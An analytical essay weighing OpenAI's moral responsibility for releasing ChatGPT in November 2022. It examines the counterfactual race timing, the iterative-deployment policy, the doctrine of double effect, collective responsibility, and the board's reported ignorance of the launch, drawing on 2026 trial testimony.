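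It is difficult to defend OpenAI by arguing that a rival would soon have released a chatbot anyway. If the rival would have been just as careless, the defence relies on another company's wrongdoing, which is a poor excuse. If the rival would have been more careful, it would not have done the same thing, and OpenAI made matters worse by launching first. The defence works best if releasing a chatbot in 2022 was no more careless than most business decisions, but in that case OpenAI hardly needs it.

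Someone who cares only about consequences can reject part of this argument. They would ask how much worse the launch made the world, and the existence of rivals makes the answer smaller. That is a fair point about the size of the harm. But if OpenAI's executives were careless in making their decision, they were just as careless whatever Google had in its laboratories.

### A difference of 10.8 months

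How much OpenAI sped up the race depends on when a rival would have released a comparable chatbot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 60% chance of a rival doing so six months after ChatGPT's launch and a 40% chance of it taking 18 months. The average wait would have been 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 18 = 10.8 months, so OpenAI would have brought the race forward by that much on average.

If ten years pass between the start of the race and the first AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, an average loss of 10.8 months is 9% of the time that researchers and legislators have to prepare. A critic who holds the launch responsible for all ten years of racing therefore overstates its effect by a factor of about eleven, but 9% is still a lot to lose. If the chance of an early rival were 90% instead of 60%, the average would fall only to 7.2 months. Even if an early rival were certain, the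 loss would be six months, and it would be zero only if another company had been ready to launch on the same day.

Only companies that did not depend on OpenAI can count as replacements for it. GPT-4 and the new Bing were due by March 2023 anyway, which might make these figures seem too high, but both products ran on OpenAI's own models. Their planned release is therefore no defence of OpenAI as a company, just as a shopkeeper who carelessly sells fireworks to a child on Monday is not excused because he would have sold them to the same child on Thursday.

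The example also assumes that the next comparable chatbot would have set off a race. BlenderBot and Character.AI were both open to the public before ChatGPT, and neither caused a code red at Google. Suppose instead that a new chatbot came out every six months and that each had an even chance of starting a race. The race would then take an average of two releases, or 12 months, to start. So even if a defender shows that another chatbot was six months away, the race might have started later than that.

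### The manner of the first release

OpenAI made ChatGPT free, put few limits on what people could ask it, and let anyone sign up. Another company might have chosen differently. Google tended to offer narrow demonstrations, and DeepMind was considering a private trial. Anthropic was small and had no partner with a search engine to promote, so it would probably have worried Google less than OpenAI, which had Microsoft's backing.

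These choices mattered because the first popular chatbot changed how flawed a product other companies thought they could release. Pichai recalled in 2025 that he was excited when ChatGPT came out because he "knew the window had shifted". Before then, he thought, people would not have accepted such a flawed product from Google. In early 2023 Google told The Wall Street Journal that, because there was so much excitement about the technology, it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect. If the first success had been a chatbot with a waiting list and published results from outside testers, companies might have felt less free to release flawed products, and a rival that took the same precautions would not have looked slow.

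A rival's chatbot could also have been worse. Meta had already withdrawn Galactica under pressure, and a start-up that needed attention might have left out the filters that stopped ChatGPT from answering many dangerous requests. Bernard Williams described a chemist called George who is offered a job in weapons research and knows that if he declines, it will go to someone who will pursue it with more zeal. If OpenAI's leaders had good reason to expect a less careful rival to take their place, going first might even have been right, but the rival they had in mind was Anthropic, which hardly fits that description.

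## Does the policy of iterative deployment lessen the blame?

OpenAI can defend the launch without appealing to what any rival was about to do. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases gradually more capable systems to the public so that the company and society can learn while mistakes still do little harm. If the policy is sound, a weak and flawed chatbot may have been the right system to release in 2022.

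### From GPT-2 to "Our principles"

The policy goes back to GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a small version. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* recounts that the company feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Many academics thought the fear was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

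GPT-3 followed in 2020, at first for a limited group of developers. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how OpenAI released such models. The company analysed the risks beforehand, started with a small number of users, ran pilots of new uses, monitored what customers did, and reviewed each major release afterwards.

OpenAI gave a broader reason for the policy in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). It argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand AI, adjust the economy and pass laws. It wanted to avoid a situation in which humanity has only one chance to get things right.

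In early 2025 OpenAI also revised its account of GPT-2. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company had treated weak systems such as GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. It now expected steady progress and thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

Miles Brundage, who helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, called this a rewriting of history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that Brundage said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, and that this approach did not depend on expecting a sudden leap. He worried that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. In 2026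 Altman partly conceded his point, saying that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced but had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

Brundage's version fits the dates better, and it matters for judging the ChatGPT launch. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in 2019 while it watched for misuse, but it opened ChatGPT to everyone on the first day in 2022.

### Three arguments for releasing early

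OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 is good evidence that real use reveals faults researchers do not think to look for. The company was very worried about political disinformation, so it limited the length of the texts the model could write. When it let some customers try longer texts, it found that the limit had made little difference to how often people broke its rules. OpenAI also stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing the model, sometimes in ways it had not foreseen, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

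The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is hard. An early release lets people learn the effects sooner, but if millions of people adopt the product within weeks, they also come to depend on it sooner.

OpenAI's second argument is that society copes better with small steps. In January 2023 Altman told an interviewer that schools and other institutions could start adjusting to ChatGPT while the stakes were low, which he thought better than meeting a far stronger system in a few years with no time to prepare (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*). Joshua Achiam (2023), an OpenAI researcher who acknowledges that he profits if the company does well, says that in 2019 he opposed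 selling AI at all and wanted it to remain pure research until it was much safer. But he also wanted the public to have a say in how people used it, and he could not see how that would work while only a few people understood it.

The third argument is about avoiding a sudden jump in ability. Such a jump could come from strong models that companies have built but not shown to anyone, or from spare computing power, the "overhang" that some OpenAI staff worried about before the launch. In a version of *Planning for AGI and beyond* posted on the Alignment Forum, OpenAI said that many of its people thought the safest course was for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly. The reasoning about computing power has four steps.

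1. A slow rise in ability after AGI is safer than a fast one, because researchers have time to learn from each system.
2. The rise will be slower if developers have little spare computing power when AGI arrives, since they cannot suddenly run much bigger systems.
3. They have little to spare now and may have more later.
4. So AGI soon is safer than AGI later.

The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out this case and notes that it also assumes a year after AGI is worth more than a year before, since hurrying gives up time before AGI to gain time after it.

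The argument in OpenAI's favour is that continuous development avoids sudden jumps in computing power. Suppose the computing power developers can afford doubles every two years. If they all stop for six years, the first to start again can use eight times as much at once. If nobody stops, the same growth comes in three doublings, two years apart. But a race draws money into chips. If computing power then doubles every year, growth is still gradual, yet developers reach the eightfold level in three years instead of six, so researchers have half as long to make the systems safe.

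The launch probably made the overhang of computing power worse in one respect. As the forum post notes, a sudden increase in available money could create an overhang by itself, and ChatGPT's success helped cause such an increase. Altman has acknowledged that OpenAI buys "huge amounts of compute" while its revenue is relatively small. The overhang argument is also about how fast companies do research, which has little to do with whether they release a free chatbot to the public.

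The argument about unreleased models is better. ChatGPT showed millions of people roughly what the laboratories could do, which very few of them had known before.

### Was the policy the reason for the launch?

OpenAI described ChatGPT's release as iterative deployment from the start. Its launch post had a section headed "Iterative deployment", and VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quoted from it the same day. OpenAI asked users to report harmful answers they came across in ordinary use, and ran a contest for the best feedback with prizes of up to $500 in credit. Nick Turley, who worked on the release, remembers planning to release ChatGPT, go home for the holidays and then come back to see what people wanted from an AI assistant.

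OpenAI therefore did want to learn from users. That explains why it was willing to release a chatbot with known faults, but not why it did so in November. The rumour about Anthropic better explains the timing.

The policy also fits poorly with the way OpenAI released ChatGPT. Eight months earlier, the company had said that it started with small groups and piloted new uses. Altman answered in the January interview that the model behind ChatGPT had been available to developers for about ten months and that OpenAI had kept urging them to build a chatbot with it. On this view, the small-scale stage was already over. But a reader of the transcript pointed out that OpenAI had long forbidden developers most of the interesting uses of chatbots. Open-ended conversation was therefore one of the model's less tested uses, and the staff had two weeks, over Thanksgiving, to try to break a system whose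 security nobody had yet tested.

In The Atlantic's *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (2023), Altman later had no regrets about ChatGPT and considered it a great public service, because it gave people notice of what was coming. TIME likewise traced the release to his belief that society can adapt to AI if it arrives in safe, small steps. He may well have believed that in 2022, but nobody on the staff bet on more than 100,000 users in the first week, and an audience that small could not have given the public much warning. Learning from users was a reason for the launch at the time, while preparing society looks like a benefit that OpenAI's leaders noticed once they had an audience.

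### Was the policy reasonable?

Given what OpenAI knew in 2022, a policy of learning from real use was reasonable. The company had learned things from two years of GPT-3 use that its own tests had missed, and the harm from a weak model's mistakes was mostly small and reversible.

Even so, the policy had weaknesses. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's steps would stay small. A step can also seem larger to people who know less about the technology. Altman said in January 2023 that the progress from GPT-3 to ChatGPT should have been predictable, and perhaps it was for people who had followed the technology, but a teacher who had never heard of GPT-3 faced an enormous change within a week. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life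 Institute objected that gradual rollouts can expose the public to dangers before the company has dealt with them, and called OpenAI's approach reckless experimentation.

The most serious objection is that OpenAI's account of the policy leaves out competitors. OpenAI describes a loop between itself and society, in which the company releases a system, society responds, and the company uses what it learns in the next one. But a successful release also makes competitors hurry. Each step may still be small, but the steps come faster, and society loses the time that the policy was supposed to give it.

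An example with invented numbers shows how this can defeat the policy. Suppose that AI's abilities grow by 1 unit a year when nobody is racing. Each year, society adapts to 0.4 units of this growth if companies work in secret, and to 0.9 units if people can try each system.

| | Growth in ability per year | Adaptation per year | Ability society is not ready for after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
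| **Secrecy, no race** | 1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| **Gradual release, no race** | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Gradual release, with a race** | 2 | 0.9 | 5.5 |

In the table, gradual release is by far the best policy if competitors do nothing, but the worst if it makes them double their speed. It has no net effect when it speeds up AI by as much as it speeds up adaptation, here by 0.5 units a year. The table makes secrecy look better than it is, since companies can also race in secret. Still, anyone who defends gradual release has to estimate how competitors will react. OpenAI did so for GPT-4, when it asked forecasters how the release might affect a race, but its posts explaining the policy contain no such estimate.

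The omission is odd, because OpenAI kept mentioning the risk of a race. In its 2022 post, it quoted the Charter's warning about one and referred to its own analysis of competition, but then turned to how safety and usefulness often go together. None of the practices it listed was about rivals. In February 2023, when Google had already been in its code red for two months, OpenAI named "accelerating an unsafe race" as one of the downsides that might "at some point" make it change its plans for releasing models.

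Before the launch, Altman had thought about how rivals would react to a release, and he expected it to slow them down. On 1 October 2022 he emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI or someone else did. He thought this would "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it harder for start-ups to find investors. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

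That email was about a different product, so it is only indirect evidence about ChatGPT. It counts against the idea that Altman wanted competitors to speed up, but it also makes it harder to claim that he had never considered how a release would affect them. Hindering newcomers from raising money also has nothing to do with helping society adapt.

In 2025 OpenAI compared the launch to a Rorschach test, an inkblot test in which people see what they are inclined to see. It said that people who expected a sudden leap to AGI thought ChatGPT was bad for safety, while people who expected steady progress thought it was a chance to learn. But the objection about competitors does not depend on expecting a leap, because someone can expect steady progress and still not want it to go faster.

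### The shock of a secret

OpenAI's best reply is that secrecy would only have led to a larger shock later. Altman told The Atlantic that the company could have worked in private for five more years and then produced something "jaw-dropping" that nobody outside would have been ready for. Google and DeepMind already had chatbots that the public could not use. If every company had kept its work secret, a few hundred people would have known how quickly the technology was improving, and they would have made the important decisions about it without the public or its governments.

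The argument for iterative deployment would be strong if the alternative had been five years of secrecy, but OpenAI was planning to release GPT-4 in March 2023, and developers could already use its GPT-3.5 models. The launch gave the public 104 days with a weaker chatbot before GPT-4 came out. This had some value, because GPT-4 would have been a bigger shock if it had come first, and a school that had spent the winter arguing about ChatGPT was a little better prepared for it. But that is a modest benefit to weigh against the haste at Google.

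The reply also assumes that the laboratories would have moved about as fast in secret. Hassabis thinks AGI might have come ten years later if chatbots had not turned AI into a commercial contest. If he is even partly right, the public would have had less warning of AGI without that contest, but more time before it arrived.

### What OpenAI learned from its users

Feedback from ChatGPT's users helped OpenAI improve GPT-4. OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and used them to train the model that scored GPT-4's answers. It also had GPT-4 check and rewrite its own answers. With both methods, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions rose from 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. GPT-4 was also 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for forbidden content. ChatGPT's users deserve only some of the credit for these gains, which also came from hired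 testers, developers' requests and examples written by other models.

A private trial would have found ChatGPT's common faults, and the mass release mainly helped OpenAI find the rare ones. If 5,000 people have ten conversations each, 50,000 in all, the trial has a better than 99% chance of finding a fault that turns up once in every 10,000 conversations, but only about a 0.5% chance of finding one that turns up once in 10 million.

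Some effects appear only at scale. No private trial would have shown what happens when half a class hands in essays by the same chatbot, or how many lonely people become attached to it. This is the best argument for a mass release, but it is also a reason to have people ready to study those effects, and OpenAI was not ready. Some of its safety staff did not know that ChatGPT had come out. In an interview that Willison quotes, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment there, called the response overwhelming and said that the team had "been trying to catch up".

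In one case the policy worked roughly as OpenAI describes it, though some users lost privacy in the process. In March 2023 a bug let some people see the titles of strangers' conversations and may have exposed payment details of about 1% of the subscribers active at the time. Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT at the end of that month. OpenAI restored it four weeks later, with clearer privacy notices and a way for users to keep their conversations out of its training data.

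### Letters and laws

There is evidence for Altman's claim to have served notice. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and 52% in August 2023. The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause gained more than 50,000 signatures within two months. Struckman and Kupiec found that the early signatories they interviewed had mostly wanted to get the attention of developers, legislators and the public. One of them, Alan Winfield, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Another, the neuroscientist Peter Reiner, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious.

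In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Digital Trends counted the order among the effects of ChatGPT's first year. A few days later Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, and 28 countries signed its declaration. The European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021, but expanded the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

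Not all of this lasted. No leading company paused, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. OpenAI no longer seems to think that exposure to AI gives society enough time. Its *Built for broad benefit* favours an international organization that could slow the most advanced AI development when necessary, so that safety and society's defences can keep up.

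To be consistent, the defence must also count both the laws and the race as effects of the launch, or count neither. If the executives' surprise at ChatGPT's popularity makes them less to blame for the race, it also makes them less praiseworthy for the public's awakening, because both came from that popularity. And if GPT-4 and the new Bing would have started the race in the spring anyway, they would also have caused the alarm. The Future of Life Institute's letter, which asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, came out eight days after that model.

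Some of the alarm was also about the race itself. It would seem strange for OpenAI to claim credit for any good that came from this alarm, just as it would if a landlord's bad wiring started a fire and he claimed credit for the useful building inspections that followed.

### Narrower ways to release

Anthropic took a middle course with Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. On 7 April 2026 it published a 244-page report on the model and announced that it would not release the model to the public, because its skill in cybersecurity made a broad release irresponsible. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic instead gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences before less careful developers had anything as good.

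A restricted release of this kind keeps some of the benefits that OpenAI claims for its policy. Anthropic could learn from real use, and anyone could read about what the model did in a 244-page report. But a private company chose who would benefit, and everyone else had to trust much of what it said about the model. Competitors could also read the report, so a restricted release doesn't remove all the pressure on them.

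Mythos Preview is an imperfect comparison for ChatGPT because its dangers were plain and immediate, while ChatGPT was a weak model whose main danger was how competitors would respond. It would also be unfair to blame OpenAI in 2022 for not copying a scheme from 2026. But OpenAI had its own precedents in the staged release of GPT-2, the private trial of GPT-3 and the limited access to DALL-E 2. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might limit some future systems to trusted users, so it does not object to restricted release in principle.

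The table gives a rough judgement of what each kind of release would have achieved for a chatbot in November 2022.

| | Faults it would find | What the public would learn | Pressure on competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private trial** | Common ones | Very little | Low, unless word got out |
| **Waiting list** | Common ones and some rare ones | A good deal, through screenshots | Moderate |
| **Selected partners and a public report** | Whatever the partners looked for | What the company chose to report | Moderate |
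| **Open to everyone** | Nearly all, including effects on schools and work | The most | High |

One reader of Altman's interview thought ChatGPT had excited people so much because anyone could use it for free. The reader contrasted this with Anthropic's private research on Claude, which had attracted almost no attention. Restricting access only works for a time, though. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, two recent Brown University graduates trained a copy and put it online. A waiting list in November 2022 might have worked for only a few months, but OpenAI needed it to last only until March, when GPT-4 was due.

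### A justification or a softer judgement?

Even a reasonable policy may not justify an act that does serious harm. OpenAI did not intend its competitors to cut corners, and many philosophers think it matters whether someone intends a harm or merely foresees it. Under the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, an act with both a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions.

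1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the agent brings about the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to outweigh the bad one.

The usual example is a doctor who gives a dying patient enough morphine to stop the pain, knowing that it might also shorten the patient's life. The doctor may do this, but may not give a fatal dose so that death will end the pain.

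Releasing a chatbot is not wrong in itself, and no published evidence suggests that OpenAI wanted a race. Whether the launch meets the third condition depends on which benefit a defender has in mind. If the benefit is user feedback, the race was a side effect, because OpenAI could collect feedback whether or not Google hurried. But in the argument about spare computing power, faster progress is itself supposed to make the world safer, so anyone who relies on that argument is defending acceleration as a means and cannot also call it an unfortunate side effect.

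The fourth condition, proportionality, is the hardest to meet. A harm is hard to call proportionate when the agent could have had most of the benefit without it, so adding up the good and the bad is not enough. Suppose a private trial would have brought OpenAI 80% of what it gained from an open release. Then only the remaining 20% can count in favour of opening ChatGPT to everyone, and it has to outweigh all the extra haste that the open release caused. The political philosopher Michael Walzer goes further in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), arguing that soldiers who foresee civilian deaths must also try to reduce them, and must accept some danger to themselves in doing so. A similar effort by OpenAI would have meant a less exciting launch and perhaps losing a little ground to Anthropic.

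Philosophers who judge acts only by their consequences give no weight to the difference between intending a result and foreseeing it. They would still reach much the same conclusion, because they too would compare the launch with the alternatives. Iterative deployment can justify releasing some chatbot to some people in late 2022, but not opening ChatGPT to everybody at two weeks' notice, unless the race did very little harm.

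The policy softens the blame. A hospital may have a sound policy of sending patients home early, because most of them recover better there. A doctor who, following it, sends home someone too ill to leave has made a mistake, but people judge that doctor less harshly than one who only wanted to free up the bed. OpenAI's staff had honest reasons to think that releasing imperfect systems did good, and they had two years of evidence for it. This makes it hard to call them indifferent to the public.

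The doctor would have a weaker excuse, however, if the hospital's policy also required examining each patient before discharge and nobody had done so. OpenAI's practice was to start small and pilot new uses, but it did neither with the chatbot. It can therefore claim only part of the credit it would have deserved for following the policy.

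## Who inside OpenAI bears the blame?

About 300 people worked at OpenAI when it released ChatGPT, and their roles in the launch varied widely. An executive gave the order, and researchers and engineers prepared the system. Some of the safety staff heard nothing about the launch, and several of the nonprofit's directors found out from Twitter. Someone who blames "OpenAI" could mean any of these people or the company itself.

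### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to find anyone who is fully responsible for the result, because each controls only part of it. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, which is often unfair because leaders cannot control everything their subordinates do. He also rejected blaming everyone equally, which treats the person who objected like the person who gave the order. He preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and by whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

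Other philosophers think that an organization can be to blame in its own right. Peter French argued in 1979 that a company has an internal decision structure that settles who may decide what and which decisions count as the company's own. When employees follow that structure, the company itself acts, and for its own reasons. By this test, the release of ChatGPT was OpenAI's own act even though several directors did not know about it, because executives could release products without a board vote.

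Christian List and Philip Pettit add in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can reach a conclusion most of its members reject. Suppose three executives agree that they should release a chatbot now only if a rival is about to launch and launching first would help the company's mission. The votes below are invented.

| | Is a rival about to launch? | Would coming first help the mission? | Release now? |
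|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Executive B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Executive C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company decides each of the two questions by majority vote and acts on the answers, it releases the chatbot even though two of the three executives oppose the release. Both can honestly say they were against it. List and Pettit think that such a group has a view of its own and can be to blame for acting on it.

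The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez disagrees. He argues that a company acts only through people, so the blame belongs to them, and that blaming the company can shield them. Pettit replies that if only individuals can be to blame, people can organize so that they do harm together and nobody is held responsible.

The launch is an easier case than List and Pettit's because one man gave the order, according to Reuters' sources. It makes sense to determine how much blame individuals can bear before assigning any to the company.

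### The executives

Altman bears the largest share. He had the authority to wait until March and would have lost little by waiting. He also had reason to think about a race. Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director from 2020 to 2023, testified in 2026 about early discussions among Altman, Brockman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist. According to California Insider, she said all four believed developers should, in the early phase of AGI, "make sure you do not ignite an arms race". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink, has four children with him, and was testifying in his lawsuit against Altman. But her account fits the concern about a race that OpenAI wrote into its Charter.

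The lawsuit also produced text messages from 2022, quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), in which OpenAI's leaders discussed Stability AI, a competitor that gave its models away. Sutskever complained that OpenAI was not "going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, wanted to reach as many people as possible and keep OpenAI's lead. But she wrote that getting a model out "in a couple of weeks at any cost", because they had heard that Stability was releasing a similar one, was "not in line at all with my motivations".

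Murati's description also fits the ChatGPT decision, except that the rival and the product were different. At least one senior executive had seen what was wrong with this kind of haste and could tell her colleagues without losing her job. It is not publicly known whether she objected again in November. If she did and lost the argument, she deserves less blame than the others, but if she kept quiet, she has less excuse than someone who had never thought about the problem.

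Musk's lawyers suggested that money was the real motive. According to one of their filings, quoted by Heath, Microsoft had told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion. They also questioned Brockman about a diary entry in which he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. Brockman answered that the mission came first but that the money "definitely mattered". This is weak evidence that money motivated the launch, because the diary entry dates from 2017 and concerned the company's structure, and ChatGPT was free when it came out.

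### The people who built it, and the people who did not know

The researchers and engineers knew ChatGPT's faults better than anyone, but they had less reason than the executives to think about competitors. Some of them did not understand why the order to release it had come so suddenly, and they expected a small audience. An engineer who refused to work on the release would probably have delayed it by a few days at most.

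The staff had far more power together than individually. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. But they were reacting to a crisis that everyone at the company was talking about. Nobody could have organized a revolt in two weeks over a research preview, so it would be unfair to blame the staff for not using that power in 2022.

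Objecting inside the company does not seem to have been very risky. KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial describe how Joshua Achiam, the researcher who had doubts about selling AI, challenged Musk at a staff meeting in February 2018. Musk was leaving to build AGI elsewhere, and Achiam thought racing towards it was "unsafe and reckless". Musk called him a jackass. Achiam's colleagues, led by Dario Amodei, then gave him a golden donkey trophy for standing up for safety. The story suggests OpenAI's staff once admired people who spoke against a race. But Achiam was criticizing a man who was leaving, which is easier than telling your own chief executive to give up a lead. He also told the story as a witness for OpenAI, where he has a stake worth more than $50 million.

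Criticizing the company after leaving was riskier. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) describes exit agreements under which former employees who disparaged OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned. Jacob Hilton, who had defended the company's record in his 2022 forum post, signed one to keep his shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, gave up his shares so that he could speak. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the terms but should have. The terms help explain why former staff said little in public, but they explain much less about what employees did in November 2022, when they could still have objected in private.

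The safety staff who did not know about the launch bear no blame for failing to object to it, but whoever planned the release without them bears some blame for their ignorance. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft Deployment Safety Board reviewed risky models before release. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director from 2021 to 2023, testified that the board's methods became "less slapdash" over time, according to Local News Matters (2026), which implies that they were fairly slapdash at first. The executives may have thought an older model needed no new review, but that left nobody to consider how competitors might respond.

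### "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter"

The nonprofit's board had nine members in November 2022. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also worked for the company. The outside directors were Toner, Zilis, the technology entrepreneurs Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the investor Reid Hoffman and the former congressman Will Hurd.

Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT in advance and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She repeated this under oath in a video deposition that the jury saw in May 2026. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in The Verge that she had seen screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised. "I was used to the board not being very informed about things," she said. She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company.

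Zilis remembered a stronger reaction, testifying that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release happening "without any semblance of board communication". This complaint must have come after the launch, because outside directors who did not know about the launch could not have objected beforehand, although Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) presents it as turmoil before the launch. Local News Matters connects Toner's remark with GPT-4 rather than ChatGPT. This is probably a mix-up, since Toner also testified that the board had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022.

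All these witnesses had reasons to criticize Altman. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss him and lost their seats when he returned. OpenAI's lawyer also repeatedly showed that Zilis's answers differed from her earlier deposition. But Toner had told the same story two years before the trial, and McCauley confirmed in her deposition that Altman's failure to tell the board about ChatGPT was one reason it dismissed him.

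OpenAI did not respond when Hetzner asked for comment in 2024. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis, wrote in The Economist that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's account of events. They pointed out that ChatGPT had come out as a research project and used a model that had been available for more than eight months. They also cited a law firm's review, which found that the old board had not dismissed Altman over product safety or the pace of development. Altman said at the time that he disagreed with Toner's recollection. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he spoke of "misunderstandings" at the trial and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

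Taylor and Summers give a reason why nobody thought the launch worth mentioning, but they do not say that anybody mentioned it, so Toner's claim is probably true of the outside directors. It is not true of the whole board, because Altman and Brockman were also directors, as was Sutskever, who as chief scientist almost certainly knew. Any of the three could have told the outside directors. Sutskever later helped dismiss Altman for a lack of candour, but there is no sign that he had told them about ChatGPT either.

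### Should the directors have asked?

The outside directors did not know about the launch in advance, so they cannot be blamed for approving it or failing to stop it. But they may be to blame for not knowing, because directors have a duty to find out what their company is doing. Toner's remark that she was "used to" being uninformed suggests that the problem was old. Zilis had been a director for two years by then, yet she testified that the failure to tell the board about ChatGPT was the first concern about Altman she raised internally.

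The Blue Bell case is a useful comparison. In 2015 the American ice cream company sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings about hygiene, but according to the shareholders who sued, the board had no committee on food safety and no regular way of hearing about it. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead, holding that directors must at least try in good faith to set up a system for learning about the company's most important risks. Food safety is such a risk for an ice cream maker, and the release of new AI systems to the public is surely one for a laboratory with a mission to make AGI go well.

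The outside directors outnumbered the insiders six to three, so they had the votes to insist on such a system. They could have required executives to give them two weeks' notice of any public release. They also had a hint of how Altman thought, because he had told them in an email on 1 October 2022 that he wanted to release a different model before Stability did.

In their defence, the outside directors had other jobs, and a rule about notice works only if executives follow it and tell the truth. Altman's reports to them that winter were not always accurate. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the board the joint safety panel had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The outside directors could reasonably have trusted a chief executive until they had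 evidence like this.

They therefore bear a small share of the blame for the launch. They bear more for the decisions that followed, because after November they knew about ChatGPT and could see what it had set off. Zilis voted for the 2023 agreement in which Microsoft invested $10 billion, according to Local News Matters. A director who was extremely concerned about the launch could have asked for a rule about future releases in exchange for that vote.

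### Does the silence add to the executives' blame?

Failing to tell the outside directors was wrong regardless of the outcome, because they could not do their job without the information. It also made a bad decision more likely. If each of the six independently had a 15% chance of asking how competitors would respond, the probability that at least one would have asked is 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 62%. Directors influence one another, so the true figure might be lower. But Toner studied AI policy for a living and was more likely than most people to think of the question.

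Consulting the board would not necessarily have stopped the launch, because the directors might well have agreed with nearly everyone at OpenAI that a modest chatbot was harmless. By keeping quiet, the executives lost a chance to catch their mistake, but they did not override anyone's objection.

The executives had spent a whole meeting of their own on whether to release ChatGPT, so they should have sent the other directors a short email about it. Their best excuse is that they thought the launch was too minor to report, since companies do not usually ask their boards about every demonstration. Altman's promise, in his October email, to discuss his plan for the other model at the next board meeting also makes this excuse less convincing.

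Altman, Brockman and Sutskever most likely did not tell the board about ChatGPT because they were in a hurry and had got used to telling it little. Nothing suggests that Altman hid ChatGPT because he expected the directors to forbid it, so the silence was negligent rather than deceitful. It adds moderately to the blame Altman and Brockman already bear, and somewhat less to Sutskever's, since he did not run the company.

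### The quarrel over Toner's paper

Toner raised the subject of a race in October 2023, when she and her colleagues at CSET published *Decoding Intentions*. The paper compared Anthropic's delay favourably with OpenAI's haste. Altman asked to speak to her. According to Local News Matters, she testified that he was worried about the paper's content while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company.

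Altman had a legitimate complaint about Toner. A director who thinks her company is making a mistake should normally tell its executives before publishing her criticism, and regulators could have used Toner's criticism against OpenAI. But his reported response is harder to defend. The Decoder, summarizing a New Yorker article, reports that he spoke to directors one by one about replacing her and misrepresented what some of them had said. McCauley confirmed in her deposition that he had falsely said she thought Toner should obviously leave. Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone, and considered it all a normal boardroom debate.

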